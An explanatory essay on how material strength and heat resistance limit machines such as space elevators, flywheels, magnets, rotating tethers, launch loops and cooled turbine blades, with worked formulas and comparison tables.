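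Deeper down, the nuclei merge into sheets and other shapes that physicists call nuclear pasta. *The Elasticity of Nuclear Pasta* (Caplan, Schneider and Horowitz, 2018) suggests that it may be the strongest material known, with a shear modulus of perhaps 10²⁹ Pa and a breaking strain above 10%. This implies a strength of about 10²⁸ Pa, similar to that of the flawless crystal, but pasta is denser, so it is weaker for its weight.

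The result also depends heavily on the model, which contained a much larger share of protons than a real star should. Pethick, Zhang and Kobyakov (2020), in *Elastic properties of phases with nonspherical nuclei in dense matter*, calculated that disordered pasta would not resist shear if its sheets were perfectly uniform, so any stiffness it has in that state comes from their unevenness. Pasta also needs the star's pressure as much as the crust does.

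### Magnetic monopoles

Drexler's argument assumes that atoms are the only available parts, and the magnetic monopole was his example of a discovery that could add another. Nobody has found one. In theory, the smallest possible magnetic charge is equivalent to 68.5 electron charges (Mitsou, 2026, *Magnetic monopoles*). The monopole's mass is much less certain. Theories that unify the forces of nature predict a mass of about two billionths of a gram or more, far too heavy for any accelerator to make. Another theory allows a much lighter monopole, of 5.5 trillion electronvolts or less, which the Large Hadron Collider might produce.

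The lightest magnetic monopole would be stable because magnetic charge would be conserved, according to Physics Today's *The search for magnetic monopoles*. It could therefore last under ordinary conditions, unlike muonic matter, whose muons decay, or neutron-star crust.

Making a solid out of monopoles would be harder. North poles attract south poles, but if the two are antiparticles of each other, they can annihilate. A pair has no net magnetic charge, so conservation of magnetic charge does not prevent this. Ordinary atoms avoid the problem because protons and electrons are different kinds of particle. Monopole atoms would likewise need two kinds of monopole that could not annihilate each other.

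Orion's Arm's *Superstrong exotic matter made from various monopole particles*, part of a science-fiction project, assumes that two such kinds exist. A string of its imaginary "magmatter" could hang 200 million kilometres in constant Earth gravity before breaking under its own weight, a specific strength of about 2 × 10¹² newton-metres per kilogram. Even in the story, the material is awkward to use because ordinary objects would pass straight through it and a steel anchor would break long before a magmatter string did.

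Nobody can estimate the real strength of such matter by scaling up hydrogen. The Rydberg energy can also be written as

$$E_R = \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 m_e c^2$$

For monopoles, the constant that corresponds to $\alpha$ is about 34 instead of 1/137, according to another review also titled *Magnetic Monopoles*. With that value, the formula would give a binding energy nearly 600 times the particle's rest energy, which is impossible. The formula works only when the attraction is weak. Furuuchi and Pathak (2025) have constructed theoretical bound states of several monopoles in *Magnetic Monopole Molecules*, but these depend on extra forces, and each molecule amounts to one larger monopole with a single unit of charge.

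Monopoles would probably be hard to collect, too. *Model-Building Implications from Light Magnetic Monopoles* (2026) concludes that searches and the Parker bound essentially exclude light monopoles unless something thinned them out in the early universe. The Parker bound comes from the survival of our galaxy's magnetic field, which a large number of monopoles would have drained. Monopole matter is the only candidate here that might be usable outside a star, but there is no evidence that its ingredients exist.

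### The greatest tension in a rope

Brown's bound, that no material can have a specific strength above $c^2$, applies to all of these and to materials nobody has thought of. A newton-metre is a joule, so specific strength is an energy per unit of mass. In carbyne it is close to the energy of a bond divided by the mass of a carbon atom. An object's total energy is its mass times $c^2$, so one might expect a bound of about $c^2$.

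Brown derives this limit from the null energy condition. In simple terms, the condition requires that a material's energy density plus its pressure in any direction is never negative:

$$\rho c^2 + p \ge 0$$

Tension is negative pressure, so a rope under a pulling stress $\sigma$ has $p = -\sigma$ along its length, and therefore $\sigma \le \rho c^2$. If a rope exceeded this limit, someone flying along it at nearly the speed of light would measure a negative energy density.

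By the formula for a hanging cable, a rope at the limit could be almost a light-year long in constant Earth gravity. The best single nanotube has a specific strength of 5.4 × 10⁷ newton-metres per kilogram, which is

$$\frac{5.4\times10^7}{9.0\times10^{16}} \approx 6\times10^{-10}$$

of the limit. Brown's rounded figure for nanotubes, "no more than" 10⁻⁸, is correct but about 17 times too generous. It is closer to the ceiling for atoms in general, since hydrogen's 13.6 eV divided by its rest energy of about 940 million eV is 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. Atomic matter falls so far short because nearly all its mass is in the nuclei, which contribute little to the bonds. Even the flawless neutron-star crystal reaches only about a hundred-thousandth of the limit.

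The things that do reach this limit, according to Brown, include electric field lines, cosmic strings (hypothetical threads of energy left over from the early universe) and the tubes of force between quarks, the particles inside protons. These are not materials in the usual sense. The tubes would not work well as rope, because a stretched one turns some of its energy into new particles and breaks apart.

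This bound is the most secure because it does not depend on the properties of electrons or on which particles are known. Its main weakness is that quantum fields can violate the null energy condition, as Hull, Quintin and Geshnizjani (2025) point out, although they expect a limit on how much negative energy can build up. Brown relies on a version of the condition averaged over distance, which all observed matter obeys, so a small local violation would not be enough to make a rope stronger than the bound allows.

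The limit for an elastic material may be lower than Brown's. Egan, in *Relativistic Elasticity*, also requires that sound in the rope travel slower than light. In his model of a rope that stretches like a spring, this keeps the tension below half of Brown's limit.

Materials made of atoms will never get near either figure, because their bonds fail at less than a billionth of it. The bound matters for ropes near black holes, the subject of Brown's paper. A rope of constant thickness hanging from far away down to a black hole's edge would need a tension equal to its mass per unit of length times $c^2$ just to support itself. That is the most the bound allows, so the rope could carry no load. Making it thicker would help only up to about 7 × 10²⁶ kilograms per metre, more than a hundred Earth masses, at which point it would collapse under its own gravity.

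## Machines limited by strength, and designs that need less of it

How much a stronger material improves a machine depends on the formula that connects strength to performance, and a different design can have a different formula. A material thirty times as strong improves some machines only about fivefold, while in others it makes an absurd design workable.

### A cable to orbit

A cable's breaking length is the length at which it snaps under its own weight, and it is proportional to the cable's specific strength. Piano wire has a breaking length of 44 kilometres. The figure is about 420 kilometres for the kilometre-long nanotube fibre made by Niu and colleagues, and about 5,500 for the best single nanotube, if anyone could make it long enough.

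A space elevator is a cable that would run from the equator to beyond geostationary orbit, 35,800 kilometres up, where a satellite stays above the same spot on Earth. Electric vehicles would climb the cable into space. No tower standing on the ground could reach nearly as high. Baen's *Beanstalks*, a chapter by the physicist Robert Forward, gives practical height limits of about 6 kilometres for a steel tower and 50 for one of graphite and epoxy.

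The American engineer Pearson (1975), in *The orbital tower*, avoided the danger of buckling by hanging the structure from geostationary orbit. The part below that height pulls down, while the part above pulls outward because it moves faster than a satellite at the same height would. In his design, the two pulls balance when the upper end is 144,000 kilometres high.

Gravity weakens with height, and the Earth's rotation offsets part of it. Pearson calculated that a cable of constant thickness reaching up to geostationary orbit would weigh 13.8% of what it would in constant gravity, as much as a cable 4,900 kilometres long. Piano wire can support less than a hundredth of that length of itself. The single nanotube can support slightly more than 4,900 kilometres, which leaves very little strength for cargo.

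Tapering the cable helps, because each part then has only as much material as it needs. Climbing a short distance $dr$ adds the weight of that piece to the load, and the cross-section $A$ must grow enough to carry it:

$$\sigma\,dA = \rho\,g(r)\,A\,dr$$

Here $g(r)$ is the net downward pull per kilogram at that height. The added weight is proportional to the cross-section already there, so the cable thickens like a debt at compound interest. Adding up all the steps gives the taper ratio, the cross-section at geostationary height divided by the cross-section at the ground:

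$$\frac{A_{top}}{A_{ground}} = \exp\left(\frac{4.85\times10^7\ \text{J/kg}}{\sigma/\rho}\right)$$

The numerator of the exponent is the work needed to lift one kilogram up the cable to geostationary orbit. The denominator, specific strength, has the same units, so the exponent is a dimensionless ratio.

For Kevlar, the exponent is about 19 and the taper ratio is about 250 million, so a cable with a cross-section of one square millimetre at the ground would be about 18 metres across at the top. The ratio is about 140,000 for the nanotube fibre and 2.5 for the single nanotube. For piano wire it is about 10⁴⁹, so a wire with the same cross-section at the ground would have to be several times wider than the Milky Way at the top.

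A safety margin also increases the exponent. If engineers load the cable to only half its strength, the exponent doubles and the taper ratio is squared. The single nanotube's ratio rises to about 6, which is still manageable. The ratio for the nanotube film strips of Hu and colleagues, the strongest material in the earlier comparison that is large enough to handle, rises from 980 to almost a million.

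Pearson proposed making the cable from graphite whiskers, which are tiny, nearly perfect crystals. Laboratory tests had put their breaking length between 900 and 3,200 kilometres, which corresponds to taper ratios from about 240 down to 5. He designed for a breaking length of 2,150 kilometres and a ratio of ten. Even so, launching a cable with a cross-section of 50 square centimetres at the ground would have taken about 24,000 flights of a large space shuttle. The Baen chapter also gives a ratio of ten, but for graphite with a breaking length of only about 950 kilometres. By Pearson's formula, that material needs a ratio of about 180.

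From 2005 to 2011 NASA's Strong Tether Challenge offered $2 million for a better tether. According to *Outcome-Driven Open Innovation at NASA* (2018), the goal was a tether almost 25 times as good as the best on sale. More than ten teams competed, and none beat the commercial tethers. In *Powering the Space Elevator*, Bartoszek, Burke and colleagues (2026) expect to need single-crystal graphene or boron nitride, and describe making a strong enough tether as "already daunting".

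The taper ratio depends heavily on how strong a practical cable could be. At a density of 1,300 kilograms per cubic metre, a common assumption for nanotube cable, Pugno's lowest estimate of 15 GPa gives a taper ratio of about 67, and Drexler's 33 GPa gives about 7. With a safety factor of two, the ratios rise to about 4,500 and 46, roughly a hundredfold difference, though the strength estimates differ by little more than a factor of two.

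If the cable is good enough, the next limit is power. Lifting a kilogram to geostationary orbit takes about fifty times the energy that a kilogram of good lithium battery stores, so a battery could not lift even its own weight that far. Bartoszek's group plans for climbers of about 20 tonnes, more than half of it cargo. Near the ground, one climbing at 20 metres per second would need about 4 megawatts. The group considered sending this power by laser, by microwaves or through the cable, as well as collecting sunlight.

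Microwaves may have to stay below 230 watts per square metre in the upper atmosphere to avoid disrupting communications, and at that intensity even a perfect receiver would need to be about 130 metres on a side to collect 4 megawatts. Lasers allow much smaller receivers but need large installations on the ground. A tether that conducts electricity would need alternating layers of graphene and boron nitride, and nobody knows how to make one.

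A cable on a smaller world doesn't need to be nearly as strong. Climbing from the Moon's surface to the point where the Moon's gravity and the Earth's balance takes only about 2.7 million joules per kilogram, so a Kevlar cable would need a taper ratio of about three. *The Spaceline* (2019) proposes a cable anchored on the Moon and hanging towards the Earth, and finds that Kevlar or the plastic fibre Dyneema would be more than strong enough. But such a cable would not help with the hard part, which is leaving the Earth's surface.

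### Spinning machines

A spinning ring pulls itself apart because every piece of the rim tends to fly off in a straight line. Tension around the ring supplies the inward force that keeps it turning. For a thin ring with rim speed $v$, the stress is $\rho v^2$, so the greatest rim speed is

$$v_{max} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma}{\rho}}$$

The rim speed at which a spinning ring bursts does not depend on its radius, so a small ring can make more turns per second than a large one before it bursts. That speed is about 660 metres per second for piano wire, 2,000 for the nanotube fibre and 7,300 for the single nanotube. The single nanotube is thirteen times as strong for its weight as the fibre, but its bursting speed is only 3.6 times as high.

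Because speed rises only with the square root of specific strength, it is easier to settle for a weaker material. *Torqued Accelerator using Radiation from the Sun (TARS) for Interstellar Payloads* (2025) describes a device that sunlight would spin up in space until it could fling out a small probe. Graphene would be the best material, but large continuous pieces are hard to make, so the design uses nanotube sheet. With the paper's figures of 130 GPa for graphene and 20 GPa for the sheet, the sheet has between a fourth and a fifth of graphene's specific strength but can reach nearly half the speed. The 20 GPa is optimistic, since Hu's film strips reached only 8.05 GPa in 2026, but even those strips could spin at about 2,650 metres per second, over a third of graphene's limit.

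A flywheel stores energy in its motion. Each kilogram of a thin ring holds $\tfrac{1}{2}v^2$, so the limit is

$$\frac{E}{m} = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\sigma}{\rho}$$

A flywheel's maximum speed is proportional to the square root of its material's specific strength, and its energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so the energy it can store per kilogram is directly proportional to specific strength. A piano-wire ring could hold 0.2 megajoules per kilogram, and a Kevlar ring 1.3, slightly more than a good lithium battery. Real flywheels hold less, because designers leave a safety margin and the hub and casing add weight.

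A ring made of ideal nanotubes could hold 27 megajoules per kilogram, over six times the energy of the same weight of TNT. If it burst, it could release that energy almost at once. A casing strong enough to stop the fragments might weigh more than the ring, so the safe limit could be much lower than the formula gives.

A flywheel shaped as a solid disc, thick in the middle and thin at the edge, can in principle store almost twice as much energy per kilogram as a ring. But it needs strength in every direction across the disc, and fibres are strong only along their length. Diamond's calculated specific strength in its weakest direction is about half the nanotube's, so an ideal diamond disc would store only about as much energy per kilogram as an ideal nanotube ring.

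### Magnets

A magnetic field pushes outwards on the coil that makes it, much as compressed gas pushes on the walls of a tank. The pressure is

$$P = \frac{B^2}{2\mu_0}$$

where $B$ is the field in teslas and $\mu_0$, a constant of magnetism, is $1.257\times10^{-6}$ in standard units. A hospital scanner with a field of 3 teslas has to withstand about 35 atmospheres. The strongest steady fields are about 45 teslas, which exert 0.8 GPa, more than ordinary structural steel can bear. Reusable pulsed magnets have reached about 100 teslas for a small fraction of a second, at a pressure of 4 GPa.

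If a coil is one thick cylinder, the stress at its inner surface is always at least as great as the pressure, however thick the wall. Setting the two equal gives the greatest field such a coil could hold:

$$B_{max} = \sqrt{2\mu_0\sigma}$$

The formula gives 91 teslas for piano wire, which has a strength of 3.3 GPa. A material thirty times as strong, at 99 GPa, would hold about 500 teslas, only 5.5 times as much, because the pressure grows with the square of the field. The maximum field depends on strength per unit of area, so carbon's low weight brings no advantage. Practical coils reach lower fields than the formula gives, because the windings also have to conduct an enormous current without overheating.

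Designers can exceed this limit by dividing the coil into many thin layers, each strong enough to hold back its own share of the force. If every layer bears the same stress, the outer radius $b$ and the inner radius $a$ must satisfy

$$\frac{b}{a} = \exp\left(\frac{B^2}{2\mu_0\sigma}\right)$$

This has the same form as the taper ratio of the space elevator, and it grows impractically large in the same way. With windings that can bear 1 GPa, a 45-tesla coil needs an outer radius only 2.2 times its inner radius. The ratio rises to more than 50 at 100 teslas and nearly 8,000 at 150 teslas.

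Experimenters can reach much higher fields if they are willing to destroy the magnet. In 2018 researchers in Tokyo squeezed a field inside a collapsing copper ring and reached about 1,200 teslas. The field's pressure was about 570 GPa, over four times the strength of graphene. The copper contained it through inertia rather than strength, because the metal could not move far in the few microseconds the field lasted.

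### What a stronger material is worth

The table applies the formulas for cables and spinning rings to five materials.

| Material | Specific strength (million N·m/kg) | Breaking length (km) | Elevator taper ratio | Rim speed (km/s) | Flywheel energy (MJ/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best piano wire | 0.43 | 44 | 10⁴⁹ | 0.66 | 0.2 |
| Kevlar | 2.5 | 256 | 250 million | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Nanotube fibre, kilometre lengths | 4.1 | 420 | 140,000 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
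| Nanotube film strips | 7.0 | 720 | 980 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Single nanotube | 54 | 5,500 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 27 |

A single nanotube has thirteen times the specific strength of the nanotube fibre. Breaking length and flywheel energy are also thirteen times greater, but rim speed is less than four times greater. The taper ratio is smaller by a factor of more than 50,000.

The exponential case behaves almost like a threshold. While a material's specific strength is far below 48.5 million newton-metres per kilogram, each improvement greatly reduces the elevator's taper ratio but still leaves the elevator impractical. Above that value, further gains make little difference. Doubling the strength of the ideal nanotube would reduce the taper ratio only from 2.5 to 1.6.

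Whether progress in materials stops at ten or forty times the strength of steel therefore matters a great deal for the elevator, but much less for a magnet, because the stronger material would only double its maximum field.

### Rockets in stages

Rockets reach orbit without any extraordinary material, because they throw away weight as they go. A rocket gains speed by expelling burnt fuel, and the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out how much fuel this takes:

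$$\frac{m_{start}}{m_{end}} = \exp\left(\frac{\Delta v}{v_e}\right)$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the total gain in speed and $v_e$ is the speed of the exhaust. Reaching low orbit takes a $\Delta v$ of about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. With kerosene fuel the exhaust speed is about 3.4 kilometres per second, so the rocket must start nearly 16 times as heavy as it ends. That leaves only 6.3% of the starting weight for everything except fuel.

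If the tanks, engines and frame make up 8% of a single-stage rocket's starting weight, the rocket cannot reach orbit even without cargo. Stronger material would help, because the weight of a tank holding a given volume at a given pressure is inversely proportional to the material's specific strength.

Splitting the rocket into two stages also solves the problem. Each stage supplies half the speed, 4.7 kilometres per second, and finishes with 25.1% of its starting weight. The rocket then drops the first stage's tanks and engines, which make up 8% of the starting weight, and the remaining 17.1% continues as a smaller rocket of the same design. The second stage also leaves 17.1% of its starting weight, so the cargo is 2.9% of the original weight. To carry the same cargo with a single stage, the structure would have to be less than half as heavy, at 3.4% of the starting weight.

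Staging makes a rocket more complex and, unless the operator recovers the stages, discards expensive hardware. The starting weight also still grows exponentially with the speed required, multiplying by at least 2.7 for each further 3.4 kilometres per second. A faster exhaust would slow that growth, but it needs a hotter or more energetic engine. Staging has nevertheless worked, and every satellite launched from the Earth so far has gone up on a rocket that shed parts of itself on the way.

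### Rotating tethers

A rotating tether is a long cable in orbit that turns end over end. When one end swings against the direction of the orbit, it moves more slowly than the centre and can pick up a slow-moving payload. Half a turn later it releases the payload at a much higher speed.

*A Non-Synchronous Orbital Skyhook* (Moravec, 1977) described a version that rolls around the equator like two spokes of a wheel. The backward swing cancels the orbital motion, so each tip comes almost to rest as it touches the ground. Moravec found that the taper is smallest when the satellite's diameter is a third of the planet's, or about 4,250 kilometres for the Earth.

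Moving a kilogram from the tip of this tether to its centre takes about 24 million joules, half the figure for the space elevator, so the tether needs a material only half as strong for the same taper ratio. With Hu's film strips, the ratio would be about 32, compared with 980 for the elevator, though a safety factor of two would raise it to about 1,000. *A Tether-Assisted Space Launch System for Super-Earths* (2018) puts the requirement close to an elevator's. That is roughly right, but the factor of two matters because the taper ratio depends exponentially on the work per kilogram.

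The need for strength drops much further if the tether stays above the atmosphere and a rocket meets it part of the way. *A Tether-Assisted Space Launch System for Super-Earths* uses a characteristic speed, the fastest that the tips of an untapered cable can move without breaking it:

$$v_c = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{\rho}}$$

Without tapering, a Kevlar tether can reach a tip speed $v_c$ of about 2.2 kilometres per second. Tapering allows a higher speed $v$ but requires a taper ratio of $\exp(v^2/v_c^2)$, ignoring the small effect of gravity along the cable. For a tip speed of 2.4 kilometres per second, the ratio is only 3.2, or 10 with a safety factor of two.

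The payload gains this speed twice, when the tether catches it and when the tether releases it, so the tether can supply up to 4.8 kilometres per second that the rocket would otherwise have to provide. With kerosene fuel, that cuts the rocket's mass ratio to about a quarter.

Dividing the work between tethers also reduces the taper needed, because the exponent grows with the square of the speed. One Kevlar tether with a tip speed of 4.8 kilometres per second would need a taper ratio of about 100, but two tethers at 2.4 kilometres per second would need a ratio of 3.2 each. *Space-Clock Elevator* (2026) proposes a transport system of several rotating tethers in stages, and describes an elevator from the Earth's surface as still beyond current engineering.

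The tether in these designs needs much less strength because it uses its own momentum to speed up the payload, but it then has to regain that momentum. A tether that weighs a hundred times as much as its payload slows by about 48 metres per second when it gives the payload 4.8 kilometres per second, which lowers a low orbit by about 90 kilometres on average. L5 News' *The Rocket / Skyhook Combination* suggests restoring the speed slowly with efficient engines, or by catching payloads on their way down to Earth. With equal traffic in both directions, the tether would need little fuel.

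The catch would be difficult because the tip and the rocket match speeds for only a few seconds, and a rocket that misses the connection falls back to Earth. Small meteoroids and debris can also cut a thin cable. The Baen chapter estimates that a single strand 20 kilometres long and 2.5 millimetres thick would last six months, but says a net of several interlinked strands could last more than a hundred times as long for twice the weight.

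Engineers have flown simpler tethers. In March 1993 a NASA team lowered a payload from a spent rocket stage on a 7-kilogram braided plastic string, 20 kilometres long and less than a millimetre thick. The tether slowed the payload enough for it to fall into the atmosphere over Baja California, as planned. The test transferred momentum through a cable without using fuel, but nobody has yet built a rotating tether that catches payloads and throws them into higher orbits.

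### Structures held up by moving mass

A jet of water from a hose can hold up a plate, because the plate pushes the water downwards and the water pushes back. *The Launch Loop* (Lofstrom, 1985) applies this idea to a structure 80 kilometres high. An iron ribbon 5 centimetres wide would run at 14 kilometres per second around a closed loop, with a straight upper section 2,000 kilometres long. A stationary track would hang from the ribbon by magnetic attraction, and vehicles would accelerate along the track to up to 10.5 kilometres per second.

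The ribbon holds up the track because it moves faster than orbital speed. Left alone it would fly off into space, so something has to pull it down to follow the Earth's curve. The track's weight does this. The downward force needed on each metre of ribbon is

$$f = g\,m_r\left[\left(\frac{V_r}{V_o}\right)^2 - 1\right]$$

where $m_r$ is the ribbon's mass per metre, $V_r$ its speed and $V_o$ the speed of a satellite at that height, both measured without the Earth's rotation. Each metre of ribbon weighs 3 kilograms and can hold up about 7 kilograms of track. The ribbon consists of two-metre segments with sliding joints, so it carries no tension along its length.

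The cables that anchor the structure to the ground still depend on ordinary strength. Lofstrom specified Kevlar and allowed for epoxy filling and a safety factor of 1.5, which reduces the breaking length to 80 kilometres. Since the structure is also 80 kilometres high, the cables' cross-section needs to be only about 2.7 times as large at the top as at the bottom.

The ribbon's motion replaces the strength of a tower, but starting and maintaining that motion takes a lot of energy. The ribbon weighs 15,600 tonnes and stores 1.5 × 10¹⁵ joules at full speed. Lofstrom calculated that a 300-megawatt supply would need 60 days to bring it up to speed. After that, the magnets and the drag on the ribbon would use about 200 megawatts even when nothing was being launched. A 500-megawatt power station could supply enough power to launch 35 five-tonne vehicles a day.

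Controlling the ribbon is harder, and it partly replaces the limit on material strength with a limit on magnets. At each end, magnets must turn the ribbon through a half-circle with a radius of 14 kilometres, at 1,430 times the acceleration of gravity. This takes a pull of at least 0.8 megapascals across the ribbon's width. The formula for magnetic pressure gives a required field of about 1.5 teslas, not far below the 2 teslas or so at which iron saturates.

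Magnetic attraction is also unstable, because it gets stronger as the ribbon moves closer. With a gap of one millimetre, Lofstrom's formula implies that a small error in position doubles about every 130 microseconds, in which time the ribbon travels less than two metres. (He gives 180 microseconds, which is closer to the time the error takes to grow 2.7-fold.) He proposed 150,000 independent controllers, one for each metre of these end magnets. Modern electronics could easily do the calculations, but no one has tested such control at anywhere near this speed.

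A power cut would not bring the loop down at once. Losing energy at 200 megawatts, the ribbon would take about 15 hours to slow by 50 metres per second, which would lower its lifting force by about 1%. But the controllers need continuous power, which they would have to draw from the ribbon or from batteries. If the controllers failed over a long enough section, the ribbon would escape.

Lofstrom expected this to happen occasionally. The stored energy equals the energy released by burning 30,000 tonnes of oil, so he placed the loop over the ocean, far from people, with parachutes on the parts worth saving. He also acknowledged that instability, expense or politics might make the idea impractical.

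In a space fountain, an accelerator on the ground fires a stream of pellets up a tower, and magnets at the top turn them round and send them back down. Each pellet pushes the top upwards as it reverses, so the tower does not have to support its full weight in compression. The lower part of the stream has to run through a vacuum tube to avoid air drag.

Consider a one-tonne platform 100 kilometres up, with pellets that arrive at 1 kilometre per second. Reversing them doubles the push, so the platform needs a stream of

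$$\frac{9{,}800\ \text{N}}{2\times1{,}000\ \text{m/s}} \approx 4.9\ \text{kg/s}$$

The pellets must leave the ground at about 1.7 kilometres per second, which takes 7 megawatts. The returning pellets carry most of that power back down, where the machine at the bottom might recover it. If it recovered 95%, the platform would use about 0.4 megawatts for as long as it stayed up.

The fountain has far less in reserve than the launch loop. The last pellets reach the platform about 74 seconds after the accelerator stops, and then the platform falls. Several independent streams would reduce the risk. The National Space Society's *Elevator Supported by Fountain* harshly criticizes the idea, listing "an exceptional lack of stability" and a tendency to catastrophic failure among its distinguishing features. It also warns that the rapidly changing field of the passing projectiles would make superconducting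 magnets explode. That problem may come more from the choice of magnet than from the principle, but the lack of stability is harder to dismiss.

Birch (1982), in *Orbital Ring Systems and Jacob's Ladders*, proposed massive rings around the Earth in low orbit. They would support stationary platforms, from which cables would hang to the ground. By Lofstrom's formula, a ring moving 1% faster than a satellite can hold up about 2% of its own weight. A complete ring also avoids the sharp bends that cause so much trouble at the ends of a launch loop. From a ring 300 kilometres up, a Kevlar cable with a taper ratio of 3.2 could reach the ground.

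However, builders would first have to put the ring into orbit, and a failure could affect the whole circumference of the Earth. *Feasibility Study For Multiply Reusable Space Launch System* (2021) puts the capacity of an orbital ring at 40 billion tons of cargo a year. That figure can't be checked against experience because, according to the same paper, no one had yet attempted any launch system of this kind.

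## Machines limited by heat, and designs that keep the heat away

Gas enters the turbine of a modern power station at about 1,900 K, some 300 degrees above the temperature at which its metal blades begin to melt. The blades survive because cooler air flows through and over them. When the hottest thing in a machine is a gas, designers can often keep much of the heat away from the solid parts. This is much harder when the heat is produced inside a solid or has to leave through one.

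### Gas turbines and Carnot's formula

A heat engine takes in heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and releases the rest to something cold. The French engineer Sadi Carnot showed in 1824 that there is a maximum to the share it can turn into work. In modern terms, heat $Q$ entering at temperature $T_h$ brings entropy $Q/T_h$ with it. The engine cannot destroy entropy, so it must release at least as much at the cold temperature $T_c$, which takes heat of at least $QT_c/T_h$. The greatest possible efficiency is therefore

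$$\eta_{max} = 1 - \frac{T_c}{T_h}$$

With surroundings at 300 K, this gives 84% for gas at 1,900 K and 93% for gas at 4,500 K. The higher temperature is slightly above the best-supported figure for the highest melting point of any solid. More than doubling the gas temperature adds only nine percentage points.

In a real turbine the fuel heats air that the compressor has already warmed to perhaps 750 K, so much of the heat enters below the peak temperature. If the air's heat capacity stays constant while it warms from $T_1$ to $T_2$, the limit becomes

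$$\eta_{max} = 1 - \frac{T_c\,\ln(T_2/T_1)}{T_2 - T_1}$$

or about 76% for a peak of 1,900 K and 86% for 4,500 K.

The best power stations already get most of the way to the lower figure. They use a combined cycle, in which the turbine's hot exhaust boils water to drive a second turbine. According to Kelsall's *Siemens’ large gas turbine breaks world record for combined cycle efficiency*, the Keadby 2 plant in England set the record of 64.2%, verified in May 2024. Modern Power Systems puts it at 64.18% after correction to standard conditions. A unit that opened in Zhejiang, China, in late 2025 is 64.15% efficient, according to China Daily (2025).

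A plant at 4,500 K that reached the same fraction of its theoretical limit would be about 73% efficient and burn an eighth less fuel for the same electricity. But natural gas burning in air can't get that hot. Its flame reaches about 2,200 K when the air starts at room temperature and perhaps 2,500 K when the compressor has heated the air first, so the fuel would soon become the limit even if the blades could withstand any temperature.

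Hotter gas gives an aircraft engine more thrust without making the engine larger. A United Nations University review from the 1990s reports that raising the inlet temperature by 150 °F (83 °C) increases thrust by 20%.

### Inside a cooled turbine blade

Air from the compressor enters the blade through its root and winds through internal channels, where small ribs stir it so that it picks up more heat. It then leaves through rows of holes, each less than a millimetre wide, and spreads over the outside as a thin film that dilutes the hot gas near the surface. A ceramic coating, usually zirconia with a little yttria, lies under the film.

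The coating works because it conducts heat badly. When heat $q$ flows through each square metre of a layer of thickness $d$ and conductivity $k$, the temperature drops across the layer by

$$\Delta T = \frac{q\,d}{k}$$

If 1 megawatt flows into each square metre of the blade, the temperature drops by about 170 degrees across a quarter of a millimetre of coating with a conductivity of 1.5 watts per metre per kelvin. It drops by only 40 degrees across a millimetre of nickel alloy, which conducts heat about 17 times as well. Plausible values for the gas and the cooling air give roughly the following temperatures.

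| Place | Temperature (K) | In °C |
|---|---|---|
| Hot gas | 1,900 | 1,630 |
| Film of cooler air mixed with gas | 1,620 | 1,350 |
| Outer surface of the coating | 1,360 | 1,090 |
| Metal just under the coating | 1,190 | 920 |
| Inner surface of the metal | 1,150 | 880 |
| Cooling air in the channels | 800 | 530 |

In the same simple model, removing the coating makes the metal about 100 degrees hotter. Removing the film as well makes it about 270 degrees hotter, and at that temperature a spinning blade would quickly stretch and fail.

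Cooling typically uses about a fifth of the compressor's air. The engine does work to compress this air but gets less work back from it than from the hot gas. The channels and holes also make blades expensive to cast and drill. Coatings eventually flake. Creep speeds up so sharply with temperature that a blade running 15 or 20 degrees too hot can lose half its life.

Cooling has made possible much of the rise in turbine temperatures that people once expected from new materials. According to the United Nations University review, turbine temperatures rose by 6 to 7 °C a year from the 1960s, and there was hope that ceramic composites would eventually raise them from about 1,000 to 1,500 °C. Gas temperatures have since passed 1,500 °C in turbines with metal blades. The metal's temperature changed much less, staying roughly between 700 and 1,000 °C through a long series of alloys in a University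 of Pisa chart covering 1940 to 2010. NETL, a US government energy laboratory, judged that alloys and coatings were approaching their best possible performance, and that any further rise in gas temperature would have to come from better cooling.

That may be too pessimistic, because a better material and better cooling multiply each other's benefits. Engineers measure cooling by its effectiveness,

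$$\phi = \frac{T_{gas} - T_{metal}}{T_{gas} - T_{air}}$$

which is about 0.65 for the blade in the table. If $\phi$ and the temperature of the cooling air stay the same, each extra degree the metal can bear lets the gas run nearly three degrees hotter. Alternatively, designers can keep the gas at 1,900 K and use less air. A blade that could run at 1,590 K would need an effectiveness of only 0.28.

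### Alloys and composites in use

Silicon carbide reinforced with silicon carbide fibres can work at about 1,590 K and weighs a third as much as nickel alloy. Airliner engines have used it since 2016, mainly in parts that don't spin. The fibres stop cracks from running straight through, which makes the composite much less brittle than a plain ceramic. But steam in the burnt gas slowly eats away its surface, so it needs a protective coating too.

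The table gives approximate working temperatures for this and other high-temperature materials.

| Material | Temperature (K) | In °C | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-crystal nickel alloy | 1,370 | 1,100 | Turbine blades |
| Silicon carbide composite | 1,590 | 1,320 | Static parts of jet engines |
| Coated niobium alloy C-103 | 1,640 | 1,370 | Rocket nozzles |
| Coated carbon-carbon composite | 1,920 | 1,650 | Edges of the Space Shuttle's wings |
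| Rhenium lined with iridium | 2,470 | 2,200 | Small rocket thrusters |

Niobium, molybdenum and tungsten alloys stay strong at temperatures that would melt nickel, but they burn or crumble in hot air unless a coating protects them. They are easier to use in a vacuum. Even the rhenium thruster runs nearly 1,800 degrees below the melting point of hafnium carbide, so engineers are still far from the limit on melting temperature.

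### Rocket chambers and heat shields

The Space Shuttle's main engines burned hydrogen and oxygen at about 3,600 K in a chamber lined with a copper alloy that melts at about 1,350 K. Before burning, very cold hydrogen ran through 390 narrow channels in the liner. At the throat, the narrowest part of the chamber, about 160 megawatts of heat flowed into each square metre of the liner. The copper between the flame and the hydrogen was about 0.7 millimetres thick, and the conduction formula gives a temperature drop of about 350 degrees across it. Copper was a better choice than a metal with a higher melting point because it conducts heat so well.

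Engineers call this regenerative cooling because the fuel carries the heat back into the chamber, so little is wasted. But forcing hydrogen through the channels takes extra pumping power, and repeated firings strain the copper until it thins and cracks. The Shuttle engine had a design life of only about seven and a half hours of firing. A wall that needed no cooling would make the engine simpler and might make it last longer, but it would not make the flame hotter.

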